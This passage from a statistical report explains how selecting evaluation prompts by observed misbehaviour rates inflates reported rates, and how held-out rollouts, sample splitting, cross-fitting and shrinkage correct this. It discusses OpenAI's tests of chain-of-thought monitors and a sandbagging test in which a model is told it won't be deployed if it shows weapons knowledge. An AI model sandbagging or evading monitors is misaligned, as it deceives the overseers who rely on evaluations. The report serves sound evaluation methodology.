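| 0 points (all prompts alike) | 10 | 264 | 23.2% | 10.0% |
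| 6.5 points | 10 | 267 | 25.8% | 15.3% |
| 12.2 points (running pool) | 10 | 250 | 31.5% | 24.4% |
| 12.2 points | 30 | 197 | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| 12.2 points | 100 | 177 | 32.6% | 31.5% |
| 24.5 points | 10 | 106 | 45.8% | 44.1% |

Going from 10 rollouts to 100 cuts the overstatement in the running pool from about 7 points to about 1. A pool whose prompts differ greatly from one another gets almost the same benefit at 10 rollouts, so the number needed depends on the pool. Evaluators can estimate r for their own pool by running every prompt in two equal batches and correlating the two sets of observed rates. If the prompts' true rates haven't changed between the batches, that correlation estimates r for the number of rollouts in each batch.

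The straight-line formula is exact only for Beta-shaped pools. Suppose half the prompts in a pool never cause misbehaviour and the rest cause it half the time, for an average rate of 25%. A prompt with two bad rollouts in ten must be one of the 50% prompts, since the others never produce any. Its observed rate of 20% is just below the pool's average, but its expected rate on new rollouts is 50%, well above it. Scores regress towards wherever the plausible true rates are concentrated, which may be far from the overall average when the pool's rates fall into separate clusters.

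### Picking the best of several candidates

Developers face the winner's curse when they test several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions and scored them on a small set of questions, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 separate questions.

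Their formula for how much the best version's score overstates its quality has the same ingredients as the one for prompts. When the questions are fresh and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected overstatement is

(1 − r) × s × c,

where s is the standard deviation of the measured differences between versions, r is the share of their variance that is real, and c is a constant that depends on the number of versions, about 1.03 for four. With 16 questions for choosing, the winner's real lead over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions of that share were off by 0.064 on average. Hu and Tang took the inputs from the same runs, so this supports the form of the equation more than its use for forecasting.

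Repeated rounds of selection inflated scores more than a single choice did. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The formula covers a single choice on fresh questions, so it doesn't predict these cumulative gaps.

The problem also grows slowly with the number of candidates. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that the best of K noisy readings overstates its true value by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, where s is now the noise in one reading. They chose among 10 to about 30 versions of the software around a planning agent, scored from 0 to 1. With one rollout per task, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06, which is large compared with their smaller model's starting score of about 0.16. Averaging four rollouts per task halves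 the limit.

### When the average is right but other numbers are wrong

If the pool and the cut-offs are both symmetric about 50%, upward and downward luck cancel in the average. For example, in a pool where every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally common (a Beta(1, 1) distribution), ten rollouts and the "2 to 8" filter give kept prompts that average 50% on both the selection rollouts and new ones. An evaluator who checked only the average would conclude that the filter had caused no bias.

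The observed rates for individual prompts are still inaccurate. Prompts with eight bad rollouts out of ten have an expected true rate of 9/12, or 75%, and those with two have an expected true rate of 25%. If the evaluator labels the prompts with an observed rate of 80% "high-risk" and reports that rate, it will be about 5 points too high.

The filter also biases estimates of within-prompt variance, which measures how inconsistently the model responds to the same input. For a prompt with true rate p, this variance is p(1 − p), and its usual unbiased estimate is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). Over the kept prompts in the symmetric pool, the estimate averages 0.233, while the true variance averages 0.205. The estimate is too high because the filter removes batches in which nearly all the rollouts agreed and keeps the evenly divided ones. With cut-offs of 40% and 60%, the estimate rises to 0.270, which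 is impossible for the true variance because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.

A study that selects prompts on which the model behaved inconsistently will exaggerate how inconsistent the model is, even when the study's estimate of the average misbehaviour rate is correct.

### Prompts that always or never fail

A prompt with a true rate of exactly 0% or 100% gives the same result in every batch, so chance doesn't affect its observed rate. If the whole pool consists of such prompts, observed rates equal true rates and there is no regression to the mean. A filter that keeps prompts with rates between 20% and 80% would keep none of them.

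Real pools can come close to this. In the last row of the earlier table, where true rates have a standard deviation of 24.5 points, about 80% of prompts have no bad rollouts in ten and about 3% have ten. Their expected true rates are 0.5% and 95.7% respectively, compared with 3.3% and 70% for the same scores in the running pool. Scores on the grade-school maths questions in *Beyond the Singular*, where success rates cluster near the extremes, should therefore regress less than scores on the harder reasoning questions in the same study.

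A prompt that produces no unsafe responses in a few runs can still produce some when it is run again. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one test and then 150 times each in a separate test. The overall share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-run test, 790 produced at least one in the 150-run test.

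That is 16% of the apparently safe prompts. In the running pool, about 76% of the prompts with no bad rollouts in five would produce at least one bad rollout in 150 more. The AIRBench prompts come much closer to always or never producing a failure, at least for this model at a low temperature of 0.2. Gemma 3n E4B misbehaved less, in 0.63% of responses in both runs, and only 3.8% of its apparently safe prompts later produced a failure.

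Some of those late failures may be grading errors. The automatic grader agreed with one author's hand grading on 80% of 200 responses, and with 150 rollouts it has many chances to mislabel one. A true rate, as defined here, includes such errors, so the statistics still hold. But an evaluator should read the late failures before concluding that the model is unsafe on those prompts.

### Eight rollouts against 128

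One of the more direct tests comes from reinforcement learning. Many training methods run a model several times on each problem and reward each answer by how far it beats the average of its batch. Only batches that mix right and wrong answers count, as in *DAPO*. This is equivalent to keeping only problems with between 1 and n − 1 correct answers in n runs. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias this filter causes.

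They start from one problem with a fixed true rate p of right answers. If the trainer looks only at its mixed batches, the average observed rate is

(p − p^n)/(1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n).

Discarding the uniform batches makes hard problems look easier than they are and easy problems look harder. With batches of eight, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time averages 17.6% in the remaining batches, and one that it solves 90% of the time averages 82.4%. There is no bias at exactly 50%.

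In a separate experiment, the researchers ran Qwen3-4B-Base eight times each on problems from two maths sets. From each set, they picked 50 problems that the model got right exactly once and 50 that it got wrong exactly once, then ran the model 128 times on each of those problems. One in eight equals 16 in 128, so a problem's rate had become more extreme if the result that appeared once in the first run appeared fewer than 16 times in the rerun.

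| Why the problem was picked | Problem set | Fewer than 16 of that answer in 128 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer in 8 | MATH | 24 | 26 |
| One right answer in 8 | DAPO-Math-17k | 15 | 35 |
| One wrong answer in 8 | MATH | 12 | 38 |
| One wrong answer in 8 | DAPO-Math-17k | 21 | 29 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the 72 problems that got fewer than 16 right answers out of 128 when run again, because a trainer would give their rare answers too little weight. The other 128 of the 200 problems kept the same rate or moved towards the middle, and they were the majority in every group of 50, which is ordinary regression to the mean. If all true rates were equally common, a problem that first got one right answer in eight would have an expected true rate of 20%, and about 15 of every 50 such problems would get fewer than 16 right out of 128.

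The theorem and the counts are compatible because the theorem describes which observed rates pass the filter for a given true rate, while the experiment measures the true rates of prompts with a given observed rate. An evaluator with a score of one in eight knows only the observed rate, and needs to know how often the other prompts in the pool produce misbehaviour to interpret it.

The table shows which way most problems moved, but it can't show which individual problems moved, because a problem with a true rate of exactly 12.5% would get a count below 16 in nearly half of all reruns.

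### Correlations and worst cases

Two quantities can also be correlated because the same random variation affects both. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers by running benchmark questions 20 times on their own and 20 times with a long string of made-up words in front. They then asked whether accuracy changed most on the questions where the model was least consistent to begin with.

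The rank correlation between a question's initial uncertainty and the squared change in its accuracy was 0.66 when both measurements used all the runs, and 0.21 when each used separate runs.

The same runs can inflate the figure. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, with or without the extra text, but by bad luck gets only 16 of the first 20 right without it. The estimated uncertainty, p(1 − p), is then 0.16 instead of about 0.05. The question also looks sensitive to the extra text, because accuracy in the second batch, with the text added, will probably be back near 95%, an apparent gain of 15 points.

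Removing this bias accounts for only part of the fall from 0.66 to 0.21. Splitting the runs also leaves fewer for each measurement, which adds noise and weakens any correlation. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimate that even a perfect relationship would have produced a measured correlation of only about 0.43. Dividing 0.21 by 0.43 suggests an underlying correlation of roughly 0.5, so the link is probably real but weaker than it first looked. They also simulated a case in which the text shifts every question's log-odds equally, and the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04.

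The same study shows the winner's curse in a measure of worst cases. For each model, the researchers picked the 10% of questions where the extra text reduced accuracy most and averaged the loss. The next table compares the average loss when they used the same runs to pick the questions and measure the loss with the average when they used separate runs for each step. The last column gives the correlation between the changes measured in two halves of the runs, which estimates how much of the variation between questions is real.

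| Model and benchmark | Loss on the same runs | Loss on separate runs | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 points | 5.3 points | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 points | 12.0 points | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 points | 29.0 points | 0.73 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 56.5 points | 51.8 points | 0.87 |

The loss hardly shrinks where the halves agree closely, but most of it disappears where they agree poorly. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the researchers estimated that luck alone would produce a "worst-case loss" of 10.6 points if the text had no effect. The figures from separate runs aren't exact corrections of the others, because picking questions with half the runs gives a slightly different set.

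Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people looking at pictures. They picked the small regions of the scan that responded differently between conditions, then used those same regions to work out what kind of object each person was seeing and which of two tasks they were doing. They got each right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the same analysis also scored above 90% on random numbers.

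When the researchers picked the regions with separate data, accuracy for the task fell to chance. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so that effect was real but exaggerated. They also checked 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They didn't conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

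Kriegeskorte and colleagues count weighting and sorting as forms of selection too. An evaluator who keeps every prompt but gives some extra weight because of their observed rates also gives extra weight to the chance error in those rates.

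## Measuring the kept prompts with held-out rollouts

An evaluator can avoid overestimating the kept prompts' misbehaviour rate by measuring it on held-out rollouts, which are rollouts that were not used to choose those prompts. The evaluator can generate new rollouts or set aside some of the stored ones before selecting prompts.

### Running the kept prompts again

The simplest method is to apply the cut-offs, fix the list of kept prompts, run those prompts again with the same model, settings and grader, and report only the new results. For the 250 "2 to 8" prompts in the running pool, this lowers the reported rate from 31.5% to about 24.4%.

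Ten new rollouts on each kept prompt come to 2,500, a quarter of the number used for selection. The number per prompt doesn't have to match the number used in selection. Even one new rollout per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average, though a noisier one.

Pooling the old and new rollouts would bias the estimate, even though it would give 20 rollouts per prompt instead of ten. The pooled rate would be about 28%, because half of the data would come from the rollouts used to select the prompts, and some prompts passed the filter by chance.

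New rollouts can mislead if something changed between the two batches, such as the model behind a company's interface or the grader's instructions. A drop in the rate would then reflect both that change and regression to the mean. To check for this, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of the whole pool alongside the kept prompts. The evaluator didn't choose that sample by score, so its average should move only by chance unless the model or the grader has changed.

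### Splitting stored rollouts

Sometimes new rollouts are too expensive, or the model is no longer available. The evaluator can then split the stored ones:

1. Shuffle each prompt's ten rollouts and put five in a selection part and five in a measurement part.
2. Apply the cut-offs to the selection part only.
3. Report the kept prompts' rate on the measurement part only.

With five rollouts per prompt, cut-offs of 20% and 80% keep the prompts with one to four bad rollouts. About 320 of the 1,000 prompts pass. Their misbehaviour rate is 30.7% on the rollouts used for selection and 20.3% on the held-out rollouts.

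The 20.3% is correct for those 320 prompts. It is lower than the earlier 24.4% because filtering with five rollouts selects a different set of prompts, and does so less accurately than filtering with ten. About 182 of the 320 have a true rate below the 20% cut-off, compared with 111 of the 250 prompts chosen with all ten rollouts. Both filters miss about 30 of the 168 prompts that should pass, so the main drawback of using fewer rollouts here is that more low-rate prompts get through.

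The evaluator has to split the rollouts before filtering the prompts. If the evaluator filters on all ten rollouts and then measures the kept prompts on a random five, the result is again 31.5%, because each prompt's lucky or unlucky results are spread evenly over both halves.

### Why a random split works

Suppose a prompt has true rate p and n rollouts, of which k are bad. The evaluator deals them at random into parts of n₁ and n₂ rollouts, which receive k₁ and k₂ of the bad ones. The probability of k bad rollouts in total is

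C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Given that total, the probability that the deal puts k₁ in one part and k₂ in the other is

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂)/C(n, k).

Multiplying the two cancels C(n, k) and leaves

[C(n₁, k₁) × p^k₁ × (1 − p)^(n₁ − k₁)] × [C(n₂, k₂) × p^k₂ × (1 − p)^(n₂ − k₂)].

Each bracket is an ordinary binomial probability that doesn't contain the other part's count, so once p is fixed, k₁ carries no information about k₂. Being unlucky in the selection part doesn't make a prompt more likely to be unlucky in the measurement part.

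This is a special case of a result in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* by Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023). For several common distributions, they show how to split one observation into independent parts that add up to the original. For a binomial count, they draw k₁ from a hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of red balls in a handful taken from a bag of red and white ones. An evaluator who has kept only the totals, such as "4 bad out of 10", can therefore still split them. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) confirms that a binomial count can also be split into more than two parts.

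Neufeld and colleagues also prove that each part contains information about p in proportion to its size, so a part with 60% of the rollouts has 60% of the information. The split loses no information, but rollouts used for selection can't be used for measurement.

The two parts are independent only when a prompt's true rate is held fixed. Across the running pool, the rates in two parts of five rollouts each have a correlation of 0.5, because a prompt with a high true rate tends to score high in both. If the correlation were zero, the selection part would not help in choosing which prompts to keep.

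Dividing the prompts into two groups, instead of dividing each prompt's rollouts, would not help. The evaluator needs to know whether each prompt passes, and prompts in the measurement group would have no selection rollouts. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about clustering, where clustering half of the observations doesn't assign the other half to clusters.

### How many rollouts to use for selection

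The next table shows three ways to divide the running pool's ten rollouts, each with cut-offs of 20% and 80%. The last row uses all ten for selection and ten new ones for measurement.

| Selection rollouts per prompt | Bad rollouts needed to pass | Prompts kept | Rate on selection rollouts | Rate on held-out rollouts | Held-out rollouts on kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 320 | 30.7% | 20.3% | 1,600 |
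| 6 | 2 to 4 | 146 | 41.6% | 27.2% | 583 |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | 203 | 35.6% | 25.7% | 406 |
| 10, then 10 new | 2 to 8 | 250 | 31.5% | 24.4% | 2,500 |

Moving one rollout from measurement to selection cuts the kept set from 320 prompts to 146. One bad rollout in five is exactly 20%, which meets the cut-off, but one in six is 17%, so a prompt then needs two bad rollouts to be kept. An evaluator who splits a small number of rollouts should write the cut-offs as counts and check which counts they allow before running the filter.

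Splitting also uses held-out rollouts on prompts that the filter removes. In the five-and-five split, 3,400 of the 5,000 held-out rollouts belong to discarded prompts. They give an average rate of 5.1% for the discarded prompts but don't contribute to the estimate for the kept ones.

An evaluator who hasn't run anything yet can do better by splitting the 10,000 rollouts into two stages. The first stage runs eight rollouts on each of the 1,000 prompts, after which about 203 prompts are kept. The second stage runs the remaining 2,000 rollouts on only those prompts, which gives each one nearly ten held-out rollouts instead of the two that an eight-and-two split would leave.

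### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses both halves of the data to select prompts and to measure them, whereas a single split uses one half for each task. The evaluator selects prompts on part A and measures them on part B, then selects on part B and measures on part A, and averages the two results.

In the running pool, each direction keeps about 320 prompts and has an expected rate of 20.3%, so their average has the same expected rate but less noise than either one alone. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for experiments that pick the best of several treatments, describes the same trade-off. Splitting the data removes the winner's curse but widens the confidence interval and may lead to the wrong treatment being picked. Swapping the parts recovers some of the lost precision.

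About 186 prompts pass the filter in both directions, and another 267 pass in only one. The cross-fitted rate is an average over the lists from both directions, with the 186 counted twice. That is fine for estimating what such a filter keeps on average, but an evaluator who wants one fixed list to publish or reuse should use a single split or new rollouts.

Keeping only the 186 prompts that pass in both parts uses both parts for selection, so no rollouts are held out. The observed rate for those prompts over all ten rollouts is 34.0%, while their true rates average 26.0%.

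The result also depends slightly on the particular shuffle. Repeating the procedure with many shuffles and averaging the results removes most of that dependence, though it can't remove the noise in the original ten rollouts. The evaluator has to average the results from all the shuffles, because picking the best one would be another form of selection.

### OpenAI's filter for the effect of an addition

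The same methods work when evaluators select prompts by the effect of a change. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can spot the influence of an addition to the prompt. The original rule kept only problems where the addition had a positive observed effect, since the others give a monitor nothing to detect.

Their score for the monitor requires an estimate of how much of the behaviour the addition caused. Dividing the total effect by the rate with the addition gives the smallest share of the behaviour that the addition could have caused. For instance, if the rate rises from 25% to 85%, the total effect is 60 percentage points and the share is 60/85, or about 71%. A good monitor should flag at least that share of the responses that show the behaviour.

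When the addition does nothing, the share should be zero, but chance can make it look large. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues published a replacement for the rule, with 30 rollouts in each arm as before:

1. Split each arm at random, with 60% of the rollouts (18) for selection and 40% (12) for measurement.
2. On the selection part, compute the total effect and its standard error. Keep the problem only if the effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. This is the Wald rule.
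3. Compute the monitor's score on the measurement part, and only if the effect is positive there too.
4. Average the scores over the problems that remain.

For example, suppose the behaviour appears in 4 of 18 selection rollouts without the addition and in 11 of 18 with it. The effect is 39 percentage points and its standard error is about 15, so the threshold is 30 points and the problem passes. If the behaviour then appears in 3 of 12 measurement rollouts without the addition and in 6 of 12 with it, the score uses an effect of 25 points.

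Guan and colleagues did more than apply the Wald rule to all 30 rollouts per arm, because that alone would inflate the effects that enter the score through the winner's curse. Suppose the behaviour occurs half the time with or without the addition. The standard error with 30 rollouts per arm is about 13 points, so a problem needs an apparent rise of about 25 points to pass. By a normal approximation, the problems that pass show an average rise of about 30 points. For example, the observed rates could be 35% without the addition and 65% with it. The monitor would then have to flag at least 46% of the responses that show the behaviour, although the addition caused none of them.

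The next table compares the rules on 1,000 problems of this kind, none of which has any true effect.

| Rule | Problems kept | Average rise on them |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise, on all 30 rollouts per arm | about 450 | 11 points |
| Wald rule, on all 30 | about 25 | 30 points |
| Wald rule on 18, measured on the other 12 | about 25 | 0 points |
| The same, but requiring a rise on the 12 as well | about 12 | 16 points |

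The last row is OpenAI's method. Guan and colleagues correctly write that luck in the selection part does not inflate the measurement part, but their third step also selects on the measurement part by dropping every problem whose measured effect is zero or negative. Problems with no true effect that survive both steps therefore still show an average rise of about 16 points, using the same normal approximation as the other Wald rows. An exact count gives about 19 points, because ties are common with 12 rollouts per arm and the rule drops those too.

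For problems with no effect, the main benefit is therefore that far fewer get through. Guan and colleagues simulated a mix in which nine problems in ten have no effect and the rest have a large one. With 1,000 problems in this mix and a 50% base rate, the old rule would keep about 400 of the 900 that have no effect, and these would outnumber the kept problems with a large effect four to one. The new method would keep about 11 of those 900.

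The leftover bias is much smaller for problems with a real effect. If the addition raises the rate from 35% to 65%, such problems would show an average effect of about 36 points instead of 30 with the Wald rule on all 30 rollouts, and about 32 or 33 with OpenAI's method. However, the split makes these problems less likely to pass the Wald rule. They pass 68% of the time with 30 rollouts per arm, but only 47% of the time with 18.

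An addition is unlikely to pass the filter if the behaviour is still rare with it. If the behaviour never appears without the addition, it has to appear in at least 4 of the 18 selection rollouts with it. An addition that raises the rate from 0% to 20% passes about half the time, and one that raises it to only 5% passes about 1% of the time. The filter therefore suits additions with large effects, which are the ones the monitor's score works for.

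OpenAI calls the method "cross-fit filtering", but the published steps use a single split and never swap the roles of the two parts, which this report calls sample splitting. A cross-fit would also select on the 12 rollouts and measure on the 18, or use two parts of 15.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes the same filter for the company's own tests, with 18 responses for selection and 12 for measurement. Reflection also drops problems that show no positive effect in the measurement responses.

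### A decline that was noise

One of OpenAI's tests is about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model answers questions about dangerous science. One version of the prompt adds a wrong answer and a warning that the model won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Guan and colleagues ran this test at successive points during a model's reinforcement learning, and the monitor's score fell late in training. The drop may reflect noise rather than reasoning that had become harder to monitor, because the average effect of the addition fell almost to zero over the same period. The original paper suggested that noise was dominating the score and that the threshold needed revising.

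From about training step 600 onward, so few problems pass the new filter that OpenAI no longer reports a score. The old rule keeps nearly half of all problems even when none has an effect, so there always seemed to be enough data.

Guan and colleagues also read responses from before and after the drop. Late in training, many wrong answers came from problems where the addition had little effect, and often they differed from the wrong answer supplied in the prompt. This fits a model making ordinary mistakes. The apparent decline was an artefact of selection, but the later steps don't show that monitoring still worked either, because there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect.

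### When the selected effect is the denominator

Selecting on a high value can also make a reported figure too low. Bürger and colleagues, who keep only cases with a measured effect above a fixed minimum of 8 points, use a score much like OpenAI's. For n rollouts in each arm, it is

score = L/(K₁ − K₀),

where K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of rollouts that give a particular answer with and without some feature of the case, such as a patient's sex. L is the number of rollouts with the feature that give the answer and also treat the feature as a reason in the written reasoning. A score of 1 or more counts as 1.

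The filter requires a minimum K₁ − K₀, and the score uses the same difference as its denominator. A case close to the minimum passes when chance makes its measured difference too large, which also lowers its score.

Suppose a feature raises an answer's rate from 42% to 50%, exactly the minimum increase the filter accepts, and the true score is 0.5. With 1,000 rollouts per arm, we expect the answer to appear 80 more times with the feature than without it, and 40 rollouts to cite the feature. About half of such cases pass the filter. Among those that pass, the measured difference averages about 98 instead of 80, and the score averages about 0.42.

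Bürger and colleagues therefore ran two separate batches of 1,000 rollouts per arm. They used the selection batch only to decide whether the case passes, and took all three counts in the score from the measurement batch. Because the batches are independent, passing the filter doesn't change the expected score in the measurement batch. Unlike OpenAI, they don't describe a further requirement on the measured effect.

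Two small biases remain, and neither comes from selection. One arises because an average of ratios differs from the ratio of the averages. For example, if the difference is equally likely to be 60 or 100, the score is 40/60 or 40/100. These average 0.53, but 40 divided by the average difference is 40/80, or 0.5. In the case above, the bias is also about 0.03. It is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, and is only about 0.01 when the true effect is 16 points.

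Capping the score at 1 causes the other bias. When the true score is 1, the cap removes only the upward errors, so the measured score would average about 0.9 near the minimum effect. Simulations by Bürger and colleagues show the same pattern, with a large downward bias near the minimum when one batch is used for both purposes and smaller errors when the batches are separate.

Holding out half of the 2,000 rollouts per arm makes the measurement noisier, since it uses only 1,000. The first stage, which saves compute by dropping cases that look hopeless after a few rollouts without the feature, also slightly weakens the separation between selection and measurement. It compares those early rollouts with all 2,000 rollouts that include the feature, so some of the rollouts used for measurement have already influenced selection. But the first stage drops only cases that look far below the minimum.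 By a normal approximation, it would exaggerate a true effect of 8 points by about 0.2 points at most.

### Finding the worst tenth with one half and measuring it with the other

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used cross-fitting to calculate their results for the questions where irrelevant text does the most harm. They ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, then randomly split each set of runs in half. This gave two separate estimates, d₁ and d₂, of how much accuracy changed on each question.

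They picked the 10% of questions with the worst d₁ and averaged the loss in d₂ over them. Then they did the same with d₁ and d₂ swapped, and averaged the two results. They repeated this for 200 random splits and averaged again.

Their main results use a different correction, which subtracts a noise floor from the observed loss. The noise floor is their simulated estimate of the loss that luck alone would produce. The table compares the two corrections on some of their results, in percentage points. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

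| Model and benchmark | Loss on the same runs | Noise floor | Loss minus noise floor | Loss on separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 22.0 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPQA | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 30.2 | 11.4 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 43.7 | 16.3 | 27.4 | 32.1 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

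Separate runs give a larger loss than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception is GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where separate runs give 5.2 and subtraction gives 5.4. Subtraction probably removes too much, because the noise floor assumes that luck alone decides which questions land in the worst tenth. When the text harms performance on some questions, many of them land there because of that harm, so luck accounts for less of the loss.

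Ranking the questions with half the runs is less accurate than ranking them with all the runs, so on average, measuring the loss on separate runs understates the loss on the true worst tenth, while measuring it on the runs used for ranking overstates it. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, this suggests a true loss between about 11 and 22 points, though the 11-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 to 16.6.

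### What held-out rollouts can't fix

Measuring the kept prompts with held-out rollouts removes the bias that comes from selecting prompts partly on chance results. It doesn't remove errors that are the same in every rollout on a prompt, since the held-out rollouts contain them too.

Held-out rollouts often fail to reveal grading errors, because the same grader scores both them and the rollouts used for filtering. Suppose the running pool had 50 extra prompts on which the model always refuses, but the refusals quote the request and the grader mistakes 40% of them for misbehaviour. The five-rollout filter would keep about 46 of these prompts, raising their share from 5% of the enlarged pool to about 12% of the kept set. The held-out misbehaviour rate would be 22.8%, but the real rate would be 17.8% if the grader is right about all the other prompts. Someone has to read a sample of the graded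 rollouts to find the problem.

Rollouts that aren't independent cause a different problem. Suppose a caching system returned each response twice, so a prompt's ten rollouts contain only five distinct responses. A random five-and-five split separates the two copies of a given response more than half the time. Some of the chance results that got the prompt selected are then counted again in the measurement. The evaluator should remove the duplicates, or at least keep both copies of a response in the same part of the split.

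*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of language models that check AI-written clinical notes, gives the general rule that examples should be split by whatever they share. Its test items came in pairs, and pairs from the same consultation shared a transcript and a list of facts. Splitting by pair would have put the same transcript on both sides of the split, so the researchers advise splitting by consultation. For an agent, the shared item might be a saved web page or the starting state of a batch of runs.

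If all ten rollouts on a prompt used the same saved page, no split of them can show how much the rate depends on that page. The held-out rate is right for that page but might be quite different with another one. New rollouts with a fresh copy of the page would show the difference.

Splitting also fails if the evaluator chooses the cut-offs after looking at all the data. Someone who tries five pairs of cut-offs, sees the held-out result for each, and reports the most striking one has used the held-out rollouts for selection. If a new safety instruction has no effect and the five filters keep entirely different prompts, the most favourable of the five measured effects will be, on average, about 1.2 standard errors better than zero. If the filters share prompts, the bias is smaller but in the same direction. Reading all ten transcripts and then dropping the prompts that seem uninteresting causes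 a similar bias, which is harder to notice because nobody wrote down a rule.

The evaluator can try as many cut-offs as they like on the selection part, provided they settle on one before opening the measurement part. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* shows how much this separation can matter. The researchers used an automatic search to improve their judge's instructions and chose among candidates using 20 consultations. Candidates improved by five to seven points on that set, but the gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations, and the researchers kept the original instructions. They had measured those instructions on the held-out set before the search began, and used that set only once more, at the end.

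## Correcting the rates when no rollouts were held out

An evaluator may notice the winner's curse only after using every rollout to choose the prompts. If the company has withdrawn the model, nobody can run the kept prompts on it again. Splitting the stored rollouts and filtering again would produce a different list, which doesn't help if other people already use the original one. The evaluator can still estimate how much of the kept prompts' observed rate was due to luck if enough of the selection data survives.

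### Shrinkage, step by step

The most useful correction is shrinkage, which pulls each observed rate towards the pool's average. When the evaluator works out how far to pull from the same data, statisticians call the method empirical Bayes. It takes five steps:

1. Gather the counts for the whole pool, including the rejected prompts.
2. Calculate the average observed rate, μ, and the variance of the observed rates, V.
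3. Remove the part of V that comes from luck. With n rollouts per prompt, the variance of the true rates is about σ² = [nV − μ(1 − μ)]/(n − 1).
4. Find the beta distribution with that mean and variance. Its two numbers, a and b, add up to μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, and a is μ times that sum.
5. Replace each kept prompt's k/n with its expected true rate, (a + k)/(a + b + n), and average the results.

In the running pool, μ is 0.10 and V is 0.0225. Step 3 gives σ² = (0.225 − 0.09)/9 = 0.015, and step 4 gives a + b = 5 and a = 0.5. The evaluator has recovered the Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution without knowing any prompt's true rate. The 250 kept prompts average 3.153 bad rollouts out of ten, so their corrected rate is (0.5 + 3.153)/15, or 24.4%. This matches the rate new rollouts would show, whereas the uncorrected rate was 31.5%.

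Those inputs are expected values, and the values from a real run would vary around them. With 1,000 prompts, the fraction of each gap that remains after shrinkage would typically be within about 0.02 of the correct value of two thirds. An error of 0.02 changes the corrected rate by about half a percentage point.

The fit has to include the rejected prompts. Suppose the evaluator fitted a beta distribution to only the 250 kept prompts. Their observed rates have a variance of 0.0191, but chance alone would produce a variance of 0.0216 if they all had a true rate of 31.5%. Step 3 would then give a negative variance for the true rates, which is impossible. This happens because the filter removed both ends of the distribution of observed rates. Forcing the variance to be positive doesn't solve the problem, because shrinking the prompts' rates towards their average leaves that average at 31.5%.

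### Formulas that don't assume a beta distribution

In 1956 the statistician Herbert Robbins published a formula that needs no assumption about how the true rates are distributed. It applies to counts with no upper limit, such as insurance claims. If y(x) is the number of customers who made x claims this year, the expected number of claims next year from a customer who made x is

(x + 1) × y(x + 1)/y(x).

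The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* applies this to 9,461 car insurance customers. In one year, 1,317 of them made one claim and 239 made two, so customers who made one claim should average 2 × 239/1,317 = 0.363 claims the next year.

Rollouts do have an upper limit, but a similar formula works if we set aside one rollout per prompt. Let y(k) be the number of prompts with k bad rollouts out of n. A prompt with k bad rollouts in n − 1 then has an expected true rate of

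(k + 1) × y(k + 1)/[(n − k) × y(k) + (k + 1) × y(k + 1)].

The formula sets aside each rollout in turn and gives the share of set-aside rollouts that were bad. In the running pool, 109 prompts have two bad rollouts and 63 have three, so a prompt with two bad rollouts in nine has an expected true rate of about 18%.

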